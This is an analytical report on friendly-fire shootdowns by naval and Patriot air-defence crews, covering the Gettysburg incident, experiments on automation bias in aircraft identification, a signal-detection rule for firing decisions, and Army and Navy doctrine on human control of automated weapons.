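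The crew's most damaging mistake was to think that all friendly aircraft had landed. The strike jets had, but according to Shukla, two defensive patrols, the tankers and the Hawkeye were still flying. Anyone who believed that no friendly jets were still in the air would naturally take an unknown aircraft approaching the ships for an enemy.

Poor planning made that belief easier to hold. Gettysburg ran the strike group's air and missile defence but had not taken part in planning the strike. Members of the carrier's air wing could not remember anyone from the air-defence command attending the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the zones where jets and ship-launched missiles would share the defence. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*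 (2025) quotes the finding that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strike or the plan for the aircraft's return.

The cruiser and the carrier had also spent little time together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. One strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

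The evening's events also made an attack seem likely. The strike was the group's first against the Houthis, who responded earlier than Gettysburg's crew had expected. The strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reportedly in the air. Eyer says that under the warning in force, ships were to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. This strict wartime rule for defending an aircraft carrier puts a friendly jet with faulty identification in great danger.

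Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets' flight profiles were probably among them. The first jet was passing through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and the second was five nautical miles behind, passing through 5,000 feet. The Exocets that hit the Stark flew at about 520 knots, and anti-ship missiles of that kind usually stay close to the sea. The profiles fitted two jets coming in to land, but they did not rule out missiles, because some missiles are slower and a missile can descend from higher up.

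After hours of attacks, the crew had less than two minutes to weigh this. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the watchstanders' ability to understand what was happening. Business Insider says fatigue may have contributed.

### When a missing reply looks normal

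In a silent failure, equipment stops supplying correct information without any sign of it. Silent failures are especially dangerous in IFF because a crew has to interpret a missing reply, and what a missing reply means depends on whether the equipment is working.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 tracks approaching the ship are missiles and 90 are friendly jets. Missiles never reply to IFF. The display misses a friendly jet's reply one time in 100 when the equipment is working, and half the time when the equipment is failing.

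| State of the IFF | Silent missiles | Silent friendly jets | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |
| Failing | 10 | 45 | 18% |

A crew that thinks the IFF is working will be right to take a silent track very seriously, while one that knows about the fault should look for other evidence when it sees the same track. If either crew also believes that every friendly jet has landed, it will be nearly certain that the track is a missile.

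The last safeguard may have failed in the same way. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before a launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If the software delayed the reply, this check could not have stopped the launch. When the system let them fire, the crew might have taken that as further evidence that the target was an enemy.

Gettysburg's IFF system failed intermittently. A complete breakdown would have been less misleading, because the crew would probably have noticed that no aircraft were answering. The logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown, or about one every two hours. In the last five hours there were five failures, each followed by a reset. If the two counts measure the same thing, the system was failing about twice as often as usual that evening.

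Each reset probably made the system appear to work again. A crew aware of the pattern could have tested it by checking a friendly aircraft in a known position, such as the Hawkeye or the ship's own helicopter. If that aircraft also showed no reply, a missing reply from an approaching track would be weak evidence that it was hostile. The test could still miss a fault that came and went within minutes.

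But the watch in the combat information centre changed as the jets were returning, and the incoming sailors were unaware of the IFF malfunction, so they did not know there was anything to test. Air Force Times quotes investigators on the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

The cruiser had not reported the evening's five failures to the strike group either. Shukla considers this a direct violation of the group's standing orders, which stated, "I expect all U.S. units to have fully operable IFF systems." He also quotes a Navy definition that may help explain why the crew did not report them. A fault counts as a casualty, meaning equipment that is out of action, only if the crew cannot correct it within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a reset would not count, even if it kept returning.

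Eyer adds that the crew knew CEC was down but had not reported it. He thinks a working CEC would have removed any chance of shooting down a friendly jet. That is probably too confident, since Gettysburg's IFF replies were not reliably matching CEC tracks.

### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

Gettysburg's captain did not need permission to fire. The strike group used the Navy's system of command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This resembles control by exception, but a senior officer has to step in rather than an operator. The cruiser announced over the radio that it was engaging a track, and someone on the carrier then had to recognise the mistake and say so.

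The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's controllers, who guide aircraft in to land. By Eyer's account, some people aboard the carrier knew all along that the jet was friendly, and at least one said so on the air-defence radio circuit, but she was not persistent or forceful enough to be heard. At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed the blue symbols of friendly tracks where a missile was supposed to be. Then a voice said "Stop shooting at us" over one of the circuits.

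The battle watch captain, who was running the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ reports that others called for a ceasefire but were ignored or not heard. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the aircrews conflicting information.

Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up about a possible mistake and pressing the point until someone deals with it. They also thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second launch.

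That would have been difficult after the first launch, because the second missile followed about 40 seconds later. In that time, someone would have had to recognise the mistake, get through on a busy circuit and be understood. The better chance came earlier, when the carrier could have told the cruiser which jets were about to land. The five-minute delay mattered more for any aircraft the cruiser might have engaged next, including the third one it had targeted.

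The ship's crew did not warn their own helicopter either. It was approaching the deck when the first missile launched, and the flash overwhelmed its crew's night-vision goggles. The ship's crew waved it off to one side but did not order it to get clear, and the second missile launched while the helicopter was still close by.

The pilot of the second jet saw the first explosion, then saw another missile turn towards him. He used his afterburners to try to outrun it and considered ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before hitting the water. AP says the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact, but Shukla credits the pilot's manoeuvre. Both may have helped. The missile was designed to explode near its target, so its failure to explode at that distance would be easier to explain if the ship had disabled it.

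In February 2024, the crew of the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large uncrewed aircraft, in the same sea. The drone survived by luck, because a malfunction in the frigate's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider. Friendly fire brought down more American jets in 2026, over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz, though CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that another American aircraft had targeted the jet near the strait.

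### How much blame the crew deserves

The investigation placed most of the blame on Gettysburg's captain. It found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ quotes the last phrase as "neither responsible nor prudent", but other outlets report "reasonable".

The criticism extended well beyond him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Whether it is fair to accuse someone of over-reliance depends on what they knew about the equipment, and different people knew different things:

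| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the Aegis software | Navy engineers, according to Eyer | Gettysburg's crew |
| About eleven Mode 5 failures a day | Gettysburg, in its logbook | The strike group's command |
| Five IFF failures that evening | The earlier watch | The watch that fired |
| Friendly jets still in the air | The carrier | Gettysburg's combat information centre |

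The sailors who had just come on watch deserve the least blame for trusting the IFF, because nobody had given them the information they needed to judge how reliable it was. The handover is much harder to excuse. The failures were in the ship's own log, and the new watch could have been briefly warned not to read too much into a missing reply.

The new watch still had other evidence they could have used to question the identification. But if Eyer is right about the orders, their commanders had told them to treat anything not identified as friendly as a target. That rule makes it even more important than usual for sailors to have accurate information about their own IFF.

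The case against the captain, Justin Hodges, is stronger. Investigators said he could understand and mitigate both the faulty equipment and his crew's lack of proficiency. He also knew the plan for the aircraft had changed. He told investigators he had been surprised to learn that strike jets were joining the defence of the ships, and he had called his superiors to raise his concern. He therefore had a reason to ask, before firing at an unknown track, whether all the jets had landed. It is unclear whether he knew about that evening's five IFF failures.

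In the captain's defence, he had a minute or two to protect his ship and the carrier from what his team believed was a missile, and much of what misled him originated outside his ship. Eyer says the Navy rushed a version of the Aegis software to Gettysburg without telling the crew about its serious faults. After the investigation, a Navy surface warfare officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and had existed "across the board".

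That admission can support either side. If many ships had the same defect, the captain did not create it, and his crew could not have been expected to fix it. But more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and Gettysburg was the only one known to have shot down one of the Navy's own jets there, so the software alone was probably not enough to cause a shootdown. The comparison is loose, because the fault may have been worse on Gettysburg, and few other ships had to defend a carrier while its jets were landing during an attack.

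Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility. In signing off on the investigation, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from its equipment and its lack of proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to ask more questions and support one another better. Shukla thinks command by negation suits a force whose systems are all working, and that commanders should have imposed tighter control over who could fire once IFF and the data links were known to be unreliable.

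The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing deficiencies in Aegis, and its surface-warfare training organisation has introduced 15 initiatives. These measures suggest that the Navy does not regard the shootdown as one captain's error. Better software should make failures rarer, but crews will still need to know when IFF has stopped working.

Hodges handed over the ship on 30 January 2025 after almost two years in command, and officials told Military.com (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident*, 2025) that the change was on schedule. Some reports that he was "relieved" give the impression that the Navy fired him, but in the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), the word means only that another officer took over. The Navy says it took action against everyone involved in the shootdown but has not disclosed their names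 or any punishments.

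## Experiments on trust in automated identification

After a shootdown, investigators can rarely tell whether the crew would have acted differently if a colleague rather than a computer had identified the aircraft, or if they had known how often such identifications were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these factors at a time and count the errors. Few participants have been air-defence crew members, but the results help explain why people sometimes accept wrong identifications and sometimes ignore correct ones.

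### Soldiers who preferred advice from people

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets for strikes and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

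The soldiers' preference for the human officers counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. Whether this preference was mistaken depends on which source was more accurate. Similarly, extra detail that leads people to approve more of the strikes an AI system recommends is an improvement only if those strikes are justified. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

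A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, and quoted the study's mention of reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, it was due more to the rules of engagement than to the operators' trust in the computer.

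Approving a strike also differs from defending a ship. Rejecting a recommended strike usually leaves things as they were, so caution and distrust of the computer both lead an officer to reject it. But an air-defence operator who rejects a "missile" label may be killed within a minute if the label is correct.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to air defence. They surveyed 9,016 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

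Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered advice. The survey described the teammate as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

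Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed the human more often than the AI when the advisers were described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were described as still being tested. The description of the adviser had little effect, however. Describing either kind of adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by about four.

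The main finding concerned people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured how much participants had heard about AI, how well they answered two quiz questions about it, and how much they had used it or written computer programs. They then estimated how likely people at each level were to change their answer after advice from the AI:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
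| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

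People with the strongest background in AI switched less often than people with the weakest, so by this measure they look even more wary. Switching rates alone cannot show whether their trust was better calibrated, so the researchers also checked whether the switches were correct, looking at people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches corrected a mistake and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the strongest background, nearly 70% were corrections.

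That is better evidence, but few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The middle of the curve includes many more people and is the most relevant part for a military that wants to use this result. It suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

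Two features of the experiment make "automation bias" a doubtful name for much of the switching. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even from an adviser still in testing. The researchers also chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right only about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Participants could not discover this because they got no feedback after the practice rounds. The survey therefore measured how people respond to a description of an aid, not how well they learn to judge an aid from its record, which a crew has to do over weeks on watch.

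### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public switched almost as often for one as for the other.

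Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it, since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. Someone who recognises an enemy's tail has good reason to ignore an adviser who calls the aircraft friendly. The researchers' model accounted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The public also answered three years earlier than the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

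The researchers reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concluded that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. That rate seems to be inflated by rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, where keeping the same answer is not a rejection of the advice. The comparison covers 516 rounds played by cadets, which is nearly all of the roughly 519 easier rounds in which cadets received advice from the AI (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem. If anything, it understates the cadets' advantage, because they probably had more right answers that wrong advice could lead them to change.

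### Whether the advice comes before or after a judgement

Both surveys asked people to decide before they saw the advice, but on a Patriot or Aegis console, an automatic label can appear before the operator has formed an opinion. Older experiments suggest that the order matters a great deal.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, students flew a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Some also had a very reliable but not perfect computer that monitored the gauges and displayed instructions when they needed to act. When the computer failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Students with the computer also followed wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, although they knew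 the gauges were always right.

The missed events are especially relevant to air defence. The computer had not hidden anything from the students, but they had stopped looking.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, compared several of their own experiments on finding a camouflaged soldier. The participants, who were students rather than soldiers, saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half contained the soldier. A computer aid also reported whether he was present.

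In one experiment, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students made errors in 27% of the cases where the aid was wrong and 13% of the cases where it was right, and the pattern was similar at all three reliability levels. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to over-rely on the aid than under-rely on it.

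That conclusion does not fit the best aid well. A student who always agreed with an aid that was 90% reliable would be wrong 10% of the time. If the reported error rates applied to the group with that aid, its members were wrong 0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 13% = 14.4% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. The gap between 27% and 13% shows that the aid influenced the students, helping them when it was right and misleading them when it was wrong. Whether they relied on it too much depends on how its accuracy compared with theirs.

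In other experiments, the students recorded their own answer before seeing the aid's. Afterwards they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen rounds. Among students who had been told that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

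Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. They suggest that people who get advice early use it in place of their own search, while those who get it late have already made a decision and must weigh the advice against it. They call this evidence indirect, and the two groups also faced different choices. Students who saw the advice first could accept or reject it for each photograph, but the others had to choose between themselves and the aid for a whole set of answers. Some of them may have disliked giving up all control.

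If timing has this effect, surveys that ask for a judgement before showing the label will underestimate how often people accept a wrong label that is already on the screen. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 saw a missile symbol first and then looked for a reason to doubt it.

### Why false alarms and misses damage trust differently

An operator notices a false alarm because he stops what he is doing, checks and finds nothing. After enough false alarms he responds more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The Stark's operator went further and switched off the alarm's sound.

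When the aid misses a target, it gives no alert, so the operator learns of the miss only if someone else spots the target or the target does damage. Once he knows that the aid misses targets, he can no longer assume that nothing is there when it gives no alert. He has to go back to watching the radar picture himself, which leaves less attention for the radio, the other tracks and the rest of his job.

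In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the effects of misses and false alarms on 32 students, who did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. When the aid was prone to misses, the students trusted its silence less. When it was prone to false alarms, they trusted both its alarms and its silence less, and their overall performance suffered more. A likely reason is that people notice each false alarm and conclude that the aid is unreliable in general.

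Most crews face real attacks so rarely that they may never see the system fail to report a missile. A crew can see hundreds of false alarms during a deployment and learn nothing about how many missiles the system would miss. Experience therefore tends to make crews doubt the system when it raises an alarm, but seldom when it reports nothing.

Trust can also change abruptly. Echo Battery's officers held their fire the day after they helped destroy a Navy jet, a single error that had changed their behaviour more than weeks of false tracks had.

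### Where to set the threshold for firing

Signal-detection theory, a branch of statistics first developed for radar, gives a rule for when to act on uncertain evidence. An operator should fire when

P(x | E) ÷ P(x | F) > [P(F) ÷ P(E)] × [C_F ÷ C_E]

The symbols mean:

- x is everything the operator can see about the track, such as its speed, height and IFF replies.
- E means that the track is an enemy attacking, and F that it is friendly or neutral.
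- P(x | E) is the chance that an enemy would produce this evidence, and P(x | F) is the chance that a harmless aircraft would.
- P(E) and P(F) are the chances that a track is an enemy or harmless before anyone looks at the evidence.
- C_F is the harm done by firing at a harmless aircraft.
- C_E is the harm that an enemy will do if the crew holds fire, and that firing would prevent.

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to an enemy, and the right side is the threshold. Once the operator has seen the evidence, the expected harm is P(F | x) × C_F for firing and P(E | x) × C_E for holding fire. Firing is better when its expected harm is lower, and Bayes' rule turns that comparison into the formula above.

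The next table applies the rule to a warship, using invented figures and counting only deaths. In the peacetime case, nearly every aircraft is harmless and a mistake could destroy an airliner. In the wartime case, attackers are common and the other aircraft are the Navy's own two-seat jets.

| | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft for each attacker, P(F) ÷ P(E) | 10,000 | 4 |
| Deaths if the crew fires at a harmless aircraft, C_F | 200 | 2 |
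| Deaths if an attacker gets through, C_E | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold | 10,000 × 200 ÷ 40 = 50,000 | 4 × 2 ÷ 40 = 0.2 |
| Same threshold as a probability that the track is an enemy | 83% | 5% |

Suppose an aircraft is flying low and fast towards the ship, and an attacker is 1,000 times as likely as a harmless aircraft to do this. In peacetime, that ratio is far below the 50,000 needed to justify firing. The chance of an attack is only about 9%, so the operator should hold fire. In wartime, the same evidence makes an attack more than 99% likely, so the operator should fire.

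The wartime threshold is below 1, so the operator should fire even at a track whose behaviour is somewhat more typical of a friendly jet than of a hostile one. This arithmetic underlies the rule that an aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile unless its crew can show otherwise. The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. A commander who gave ten times as much weight to deaths caused by his own missiles would raise it from 0.2 to 2.

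Wrong beliefs about the odds do even more damage. Members of the Gettysburg's crew believed that every friendly jet had landed. For an operator who believes this, P(F) and the threshold are both close to zero, so almost any evidence will justify firing. A correct list of the aircraft still in the air would help such an operator more than a better radar picture.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, since it compares only firing now with never firing. A crew with 30 seconds to decide can often gather more evidence first, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have done.

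Designers face a similar choice when they decide how readily the computer should label a track as a missile. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. In an analysis that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, Robert Sorkin and David Woods showed that the best threshold for an aid on its own is not the best one for the aid and a person together. One reason is that people respond to an alarm differently depending on how often it is false. A crew that has learned to ignore an aid because of its false alarms gains little from it, even if it detects almost every missile.

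### Remedies, and how they hold up when time is short

#### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested trust in an identification aid for infantry, a device on a rifle that queries a transponder worn by friendly soldiers. Like IFF, it can confirm a friend but not an enemy. The 24 participants used versions of the aid that differed in reliability, and the researchers told half of them how reliable each version was. Those participants adjusted their threshold for firing more appropriately as the reliability changed. Participants who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, but their reliance was not directly related to how reliable they believed it to be.

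The aircraft surveys tested a vaguer form of disclosure and gave participants 7 or 10 seconds to make their first identification. The disclosure clearly affected cadets but had very little effect on the public. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with little trust in AI generally ignored how well tested the adviser was, while those with more trust took it into account. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that their students had ignored the aid's reliability because they were told about it only early on, and suggested giving feedback after every trial.

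An air-defence crew also needs the reliability figure to be current. The Gettysburg's IFF kept failing and recovering, so an average printed in a manual would have been too low when the system was working and too high when it was not. A display showing when the ship last received a correct reply from a known friendly aircraft would have been more useful, although none of these experiments tested one.

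A related remedy is to show the evidence behind a recommendation. This removed the preference for human advice in the Israeli study, but that does not establish that participants got better at rejecting bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to check the advice independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

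#### Making operators accountable

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in their flight simulator that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. The task kept the students busy, so this is some evidence that accountability reduces such errors under pressure.

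Telling people they were accountable worked less well on professionals. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that it made no difference, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Professional pilots and missile crews probably already know that their decisions matter.

What people are accountable for also matters. After the attack on the Stark, American captains knew they could lose their careers for failing to fire. Holding a crew responsible only for attacks that get through would push it towards accepting every "missile" label.

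#### Training with deliberate failures

People have little reason to check an aid that is always right. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Training can show operators automation failures that they have not seen on the job. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not entirely remove the risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis. Air-defence crews have less time to identify a missile than plant operators have to diagnose a fault, so even crews trained this way may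 not have time for the extra checks.

People do not always change how they use automation after seeing it fail. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice factory for two hours a day over three days. They could run each part of the factory by hand or leave it to the automation, and one part failed from time to time. Participants rarely changed their choice during a session, even after a failure. Training therefore has to teach people what to check and when to take over, as well as show them that the automation can fail. Patriot crews in 2003 could not practise this on false missiles because their training equipment could not reproduce them.

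#### Requiring an independent judgement first

Having people record their own answers first is the most direct way to stop a label from replacing their own search. The students who did this did not over-rely on the aid, but most of them refused to use it even though it performed better than they did, a refusal that could be fatal against a real missile.

The surveys show that people can make a simple judgement in 7 to 10 seconds before seeing any advice. But the participants had one picture and three features to look for, while an operator has many tracks and several kinds of evidence. A crew with two minutes would have time to make its own judgement first, but a crew with ten seconds to stop an automatic launch would not, unless one member had been following the track all along without seeing the system's label.

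### From students and survey panels to crews under fire

The participants had little at stake. Dzindolet's students were playing for cafeteria coupons, and the cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. In the soldier-spotting task, the students heard that false alarms and misses were equally serious. Air-defence crews know that the two errors differ in seriousness, and a crew member who may be the target has a personal reason to consider a miss worse. In the formula, fear raises C_E, which lowers the threshold for firing. An experiment without danger will therefore tend to underestimate how readily a frightened crew fires on a "missile" label, and may overestimate how readily it dismisses one.

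The experiments also made targets common. A soldier appeared in about half of Dzindolet's photographs, so students who trusted a "present" signal were often right. Crews who spend months watching friendly aircraft encounter targets much less often, and they get bored in a way that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

Training does not completely prevent people from following false warnings. In the simulator study, experienced airline pilots doing a familiar job received a false computer warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed that it was healthy. Since both students and pilots followed false warnings, it is reasonable to expect that missile crews would too.

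The percentages are much less likely to apply to real crews. On an identical task, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as other people their age, and a crew with years of experience on its own console could differ from the cadets by just as much. The 8.3% for cadets is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a Patriot crew would accept a wrong label.

Most of these experiments also studied people working alone with a single aid. Missile crews get information from several colleagues and consoles at once, and all of it may reflect the same mistake, as may have happened to Echo Battery. An experiment with one participant and one aid cannot measure how much harder it is to doubt a label that everyone else on the network has already accepted.

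## How much the crew should decide: Patriot, Aegis and the dispute over human control

Armed forces have to choose how much of the decision to fire to leave to the crew. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US military put more people between Patriot's computer and a launch. Critics of automated weapons doubt that such steps achieve much, because a crew with only seconds to decide and little understanding of the computer cannot really control it. Defenders of automation reply that a crew insisting on approving every shot will let missiles through.

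### What changed in Patriot after 2003

The most drastic change came after Patriot missiles destroyed the Navy F/A-18. The Air Force, which controls Army Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise each engagement. According to Hawley, this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Echo Battery reportedly still had authority to fire the day after the shootdown, so the restriction probably took effect a little later.

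Patriot crews had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that war, so nobody learned how the restriction would have affected their defence against them. The restriction might well have saved the British Tornado, since the controllers could see more of the friendly air traffic than an isolated battery could. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets out two recommendations that Hawley's team gave the Army in October 2004. The first was to redefine the operators' job so that they had real oversight of the system, and the second was to reconsider how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board agreed with both. It wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

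Hawley and colleagues also defined "positive human control", a phrase the military used loosely. Under their definition, the decision to shoot or hold fire has to come from conscious problem-solving, so a person who just goes along with the computer's recommendation is not in control, even if they press the fire button themselves.

By 2017 the Army had made some of these changes, but Hawley thought it had left the hardest ones undone:

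| | What the Army changed | What Hawley still found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing decisions | Added oversight to the chain of command | Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests |
| Content of training | Added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to query a label | Mostly additions to the old courses |
| Length of training | Little | Too short for such a complex job |
| Careers | Nothing that Hawley mentions | Crews moved on before they became proficient |

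Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. A trainee who learns how to confirm or reject the system's label for a target can act on that doubt, which the crew that fired on the Tornado had not been trained to do.

Crew certification was harder to reform. Before 2003, training focused on certifying crews for their unit's duty rotation, and the Army judged their readiness by how well they performed set drills. Hawley argues that this made crews "brittle" in the same way as the software, able to handle familiar situations but not unusual ones. He thought the Army had only partly corrected this by 2017. In tests of new Patriot software, crews had the most trouble when events departed from the script.

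The 2006 report proposed training in two stages. Crews would first master routine operations, with clear performance standards and feedback after each exercise, and then learn to cope when the automation failed. Hawley and colleagues named three obstacles to the second stage: the Army's training times and career patterns, the quality of its training, and soldiers' motivation to develop as air-defence professionals. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, the international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021) write that a programme of training tests meant to strengthen human control of Patriot did not go as planned and led to no significant change.

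Most of this account comes from Hawley, who had an interest in seeing his recommendations adopted and gives no figures for how often crews failed in the tests. But the Pentagon's testers also found the training inadequate, which makes his general conclusion more credible.

Hawley does not think better training would remove the risk. Simulators are poor at reproducing the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene, and crews rarely meet those situations on ordinary duty. He also blames military procurement, which fixes the requirements at the start and puts off most testing with users until the design is nearly finished, when there is seldom time or money to change what the crew has to do.

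His models are a few organisations that work reliably in dangerous conditions by staying constantly wary of small errors. His examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Two of the three are naval, and the US Navy also runs an air-defence system much like Patriot.

### Similar machines, different doctrine

In November 2024 Kahn and colleagues compared the two services for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found that each of Patriot's modes has an Aegis counterpart. Auto SM corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Auto-Special to its automatic mode.

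The Army and Navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several trained officers and sailors help identify a single track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In its 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them that their training would never end. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

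Human control depends on more than the system's mode. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Requiring human approval did not help when the person approving had learned to trust the system's identification.

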